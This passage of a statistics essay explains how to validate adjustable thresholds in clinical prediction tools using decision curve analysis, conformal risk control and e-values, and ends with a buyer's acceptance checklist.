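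Other tools pass at some settings and fail at others. *Robust and Explainable Bicuspid Aortic Valve Diagnosis Using Stacked Ensembles on Echocardiography* (2026) reports on a model that detects a heart-valve defect from ultrasound. At thresholds above about 23%, using the model was better than treating everyone, but at lower thresholds it was slightly worse. On that evidence, a developer should not offer the lower thresholds. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* reports that its model was better than both simple policies over "most" of the range from 5% to 30%. That may be enough for a research model, but anyone who picked a threshold in the rest of the range would be better off without the tool.

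Researchers disagree about how to treat statistical uncertainty. An editorial by Kerr and colleagues recommended confidence intervals for net benefit, because policymakers need some measure of uncertainty. Vickers and colleagues reply that a doctor has to decide now and should choose the option with the highest expected benefit, even if the difference isn't statistically significant. They would use uncertainty to guide further research instead. In their example, a model tested on 600 patients spares a net 9 in 100 patients an unnecessary biopsy at a 10% threshold, but the result narrowly misses significance. At a 5% threshold, even 250,000 patients would probably not be enough to show a significant benefit.

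This is convincing for a doctor with a patient in the room, but a developer deciding whether to add a 5% option can wait for more data. The example also shows that very low thresholds are hard to test, because the tool then recalls nearly everyone and differs from the simple policy for only a few patients. A short menu of settings with good evidence is better than a slider that extends into ranges nobody could test.

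The Brier score, the average squared error of the predictions, is commonly used to compare models, but some statisticians object that this single score hides performance at the thresholds that matter. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) argues in reply that the score is in effect an average over all possible cost ratios, and proposes averaging only over the relevant thresholds, such as 5% to 20%. That is a good way to choose between two models, but it is not enough to approve a menu of settings, because a good average can include one bad setting.

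*Decision curve analysis revisited* (Rousson and Zumbrunn, 2011) distinguishes net benefit for treated people from net benefit for untreated people, and defines an overall net benefit. At any one threshold, the choice of measure changes the size of the difference between two tools but not which tool is better.

### Guaranteeing an error rate

Some users would rather name an error rate than a cost ratio, for example "miss no more than 10% of cancers". *Conformal risk control*, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) introduced, finds a setting that meets such a limit. It uses n cases with known answers and picks the least cautious setting for which

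(total loss on the n cases + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

Here α is the user's limit and B is the largest possible loss on one case. Adding B counts the next, unseen case as a worst case. If the next case comes from the same source as the others, its expected loss is at most α.

In the invented validation set, let the loss be 1 for each ill person the tool misses. With 50 ill people and a limit of 10%, (misses + 1)/51 must be at most 10%, which allows up to four misses. The 2% setting qualifies because it missed two people, but the 10% setting missed ten. The method would pick the highest threshold with no more than four misses. It could not meet a limit of 1% without recalling everyone, because even zero misses would give 1/51, or about 2%.

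Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on a model that outlines polyps in images of the gut, with a limit of 10% on the average share of a polyp missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many individual splits must have exceeded 10%. The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, and a particular hospital's average may be somewhat above the limit. The guarantee also doesn't apply to each patient group separately, and it doesn't limit false alarms.

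The guarantee requires that the loss never rises as the setting becomes more cautious, which is another reason to run the order check. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) notes that the method can otherwise fail "arbitrarily badly". For example, when a model answers only some questions, its error rate on those questions can rise, because a stricter threshold may remove more right answers than wrong ones. The paper shows that a guarantee is still possible, but it is looser when adding or removing one calibration case would change the error rate a lot.

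### Choosing the level after seeing the output

A related method, conformal prediction, gives a doctor a list of possible diagnoses that includes the right one for at least, say, 99% of patients. In *Adaptive Coverage Policies in Conformal Prediction*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2025) describe a doctor who finds a list of seven diagnoses too long to use and relaxes the error level from 1% to 2%, which shortens the list to three. They compare this to *p-hacking*, in which researchers try different analyses until one gives a publishable result.

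An invented example shows what goes wrong. Suppose that with a 1% level for all 1,000 patients, 10 lists lack the right diagnosis, all of them short lists. With a 2% level for everyone, 10 more lack it, all of them lists that had been long. Each level is accurate when the doctor applies it to every patient. But this doctor relaxes the level only for the 100 patients with long lists:

| Patients | Level chosen | Lists without the right diagnosis | Actual error rate |
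|---|---|---|---|
| 900 with short lists | 1% | 10 | 1.1% |
| 100 with long lists | 2% | 10 | 10% |

Neither group now has the error rate the doctor chose for it. For the patients with long lists, the actual rate is five times the chosen rate.

*Post-selection Inference for Conformal Prediction* (Sarkar and Kuchibhotla, 2023) offers a partial solution by making one guarantee hold for a whole set of levels at once. A hospital can then look at its calibration results before picking one level for all patients. The guarantee doesn't protect the doctor in the example, since both levels were accurate across all 1,000 patients and the problem came from choosing a level separately for each patient.

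Methods based on *e-values* allow that choice too. Here, an e-value is a number that is never negative and averages at most 1 for the right diagnosis. To compute it, Gauthier and colleagues score how badly each diagnosis fits the patient, then divide that score by the average of itself and the scores of the right diagnoses in the calibration cases. The list keeps every diagnosis whose e-value is below 1/α. Because of the limit on its average, the right diagnosis's e-value can reach 100 at most 1% of the time, so a list with a 1% level leaves out the right diagnosis no more often than that.

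The same property gives a guarantee when the level depends on the patient's own list, as *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2025) explains. The guarantee concerns the ratio of the actual error rate at each chosen level to that level. The average of this ratio over all patients has an expected value of at most 1. In the table, the average is 0.9 × 1.1 + 0.1 × 5, or about 1.5, so the ordinary lists exceed the limit.

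The first drawback of this freedom is a weaker guarantee. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) describes the ideal as an error rate that stays within the chosen level, whatever that level is. E-values limit only the average ratio of the error rate to the chosen level. The patients with long lists could still have a 10% error rate at a "2%" level if there were only five errors among the other 900.

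The second drawback is that the lists are longer. Gauthier and colleagues tested their method on pictures of ten kinds of object. In the most cautious of their three comparisons, the ordinary lists averaged 1.18 labels. E-value lists with the same fixed level averaged 1.92, and lists whose level a neural network adjusted for each picture averaged 1.63.

A doctor who relaxes the level because seven diagnoses are too many wants a shorter list. *Backward Conformal Prediction* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2025) lets the user fix the list's length and then estimates the resulting error rate. This control is easier to understand, but its guarantee is approximate and holds on average across patients, not for each individual patient.

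Bai and Ramdas (2026), in *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure*, use e-values to certify a set of actions at a fixed error limit. The user can pick any of these actions after seeing the data, and the expected error stays within the limit. They also make conformal risk control less conservative. In a test with a 15% limit, the ordinary method had an error of 14.2% and averaged 10.8 labels per picture, while theirs had an error just under 15% and averaged 8.9 labels.

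### After release

A log that only records changes to the setting, as a way of assigning responsibility, is not enough to show whether the settings still work. For that it needs more detail:

| Problem | What the log must record | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration drift | The predicted probability, the model version and the eventual outcome, including for people the tool left alone | More or fewer ill people than predicted between two neighboring thresholds |
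| Settings nobody uses | The setting behind each decision, whether the user chose it or kept the default, and whether they opened the control | Almost no decisions at a setting |
| Trying settings until the answer changes | Every setting tried on a case, in order, with the advice shown each time, even if the user didn't save it | Most searches stop as soon as the advice changes |

Calibration drifts when patients, equipment or treatments change. A hospital that tests for drift every week will eventually get a false alarm, but e-values avoid this problem. Suppose the hospital wants to know whether patients with a predicted risk of 2% now have a risk of 4%. It starts the e-value at 1, multiplies it by 2 for each such patient who turns out to be ill, and multiplies it by 0.96/0.98 for each who doesn't. If the predictions are still right, the chance that the e-value ever reaches 20 is at most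 5%, however often the hospital looks. If the risk has doubled, the e-value will typically reach 20 after about 400 patients.

The range of useful thresholds can also change even if the model stays accurate. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* describes a drug that lowers the risk of a heart attack by 10% but causes a serious side effect in 1% of patients. If the two harms are equally bad, the drug is worth taking when a patient's risk is above 10%. A new drug that lowered the risk by 20%, with the same side effects, would be worth taking above 5%. A menu whose lowest setting was 10% would then leave out the threshold many patients should use.

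If nobody uses a setting, the developer can tell from the log whether users saw it and rejected it or never opened the control. The developer can remove a setting that users don't want, and then no longer has to retest it after each update. If most users switch to the same setting, it may be a better default.

A patient who tries several settings on one case may be working out what she thinks rather than looking for a particular answer. But if she stops as soon as the tool recommends a recall, the tool should treat her final setting as a one-time override, and the developer should not use it to calculate a default. Searching this way does not affect the predicted probability, but it invalidates an ordinary conformal guarantee. A tool can make the search unnecessary by immediately showing the setting at which its advice changes. For a patient with a 3% risk, it could display: "Recall is advised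 if you would accept 33 or more false alarms for one more cancer found."

### Acceptance checklist

Before accepting an adjustable tool, a buyer should confirm that:

1. Each change of setting alters the advice for the cases it should affect, and for no others.
2. No case gets a riskier decision at a more cautious setting.
3. Between neighboring thresholds, predicted and actual numbers of ill people agree within the range of chance, overall and in each important group.
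4. At every threshold on the menu, the tool has a higher net benefit than treating everyone or treating nobody, in patients like the buyer's own.
5. Any guaranteed error rate comes with a statement of whether users may choose it after seeing the output.
6. The log records predictions, outcomes, defaults and unsaved attempts.
7. The developer has removed every setting that failed a check or had too little data to test.
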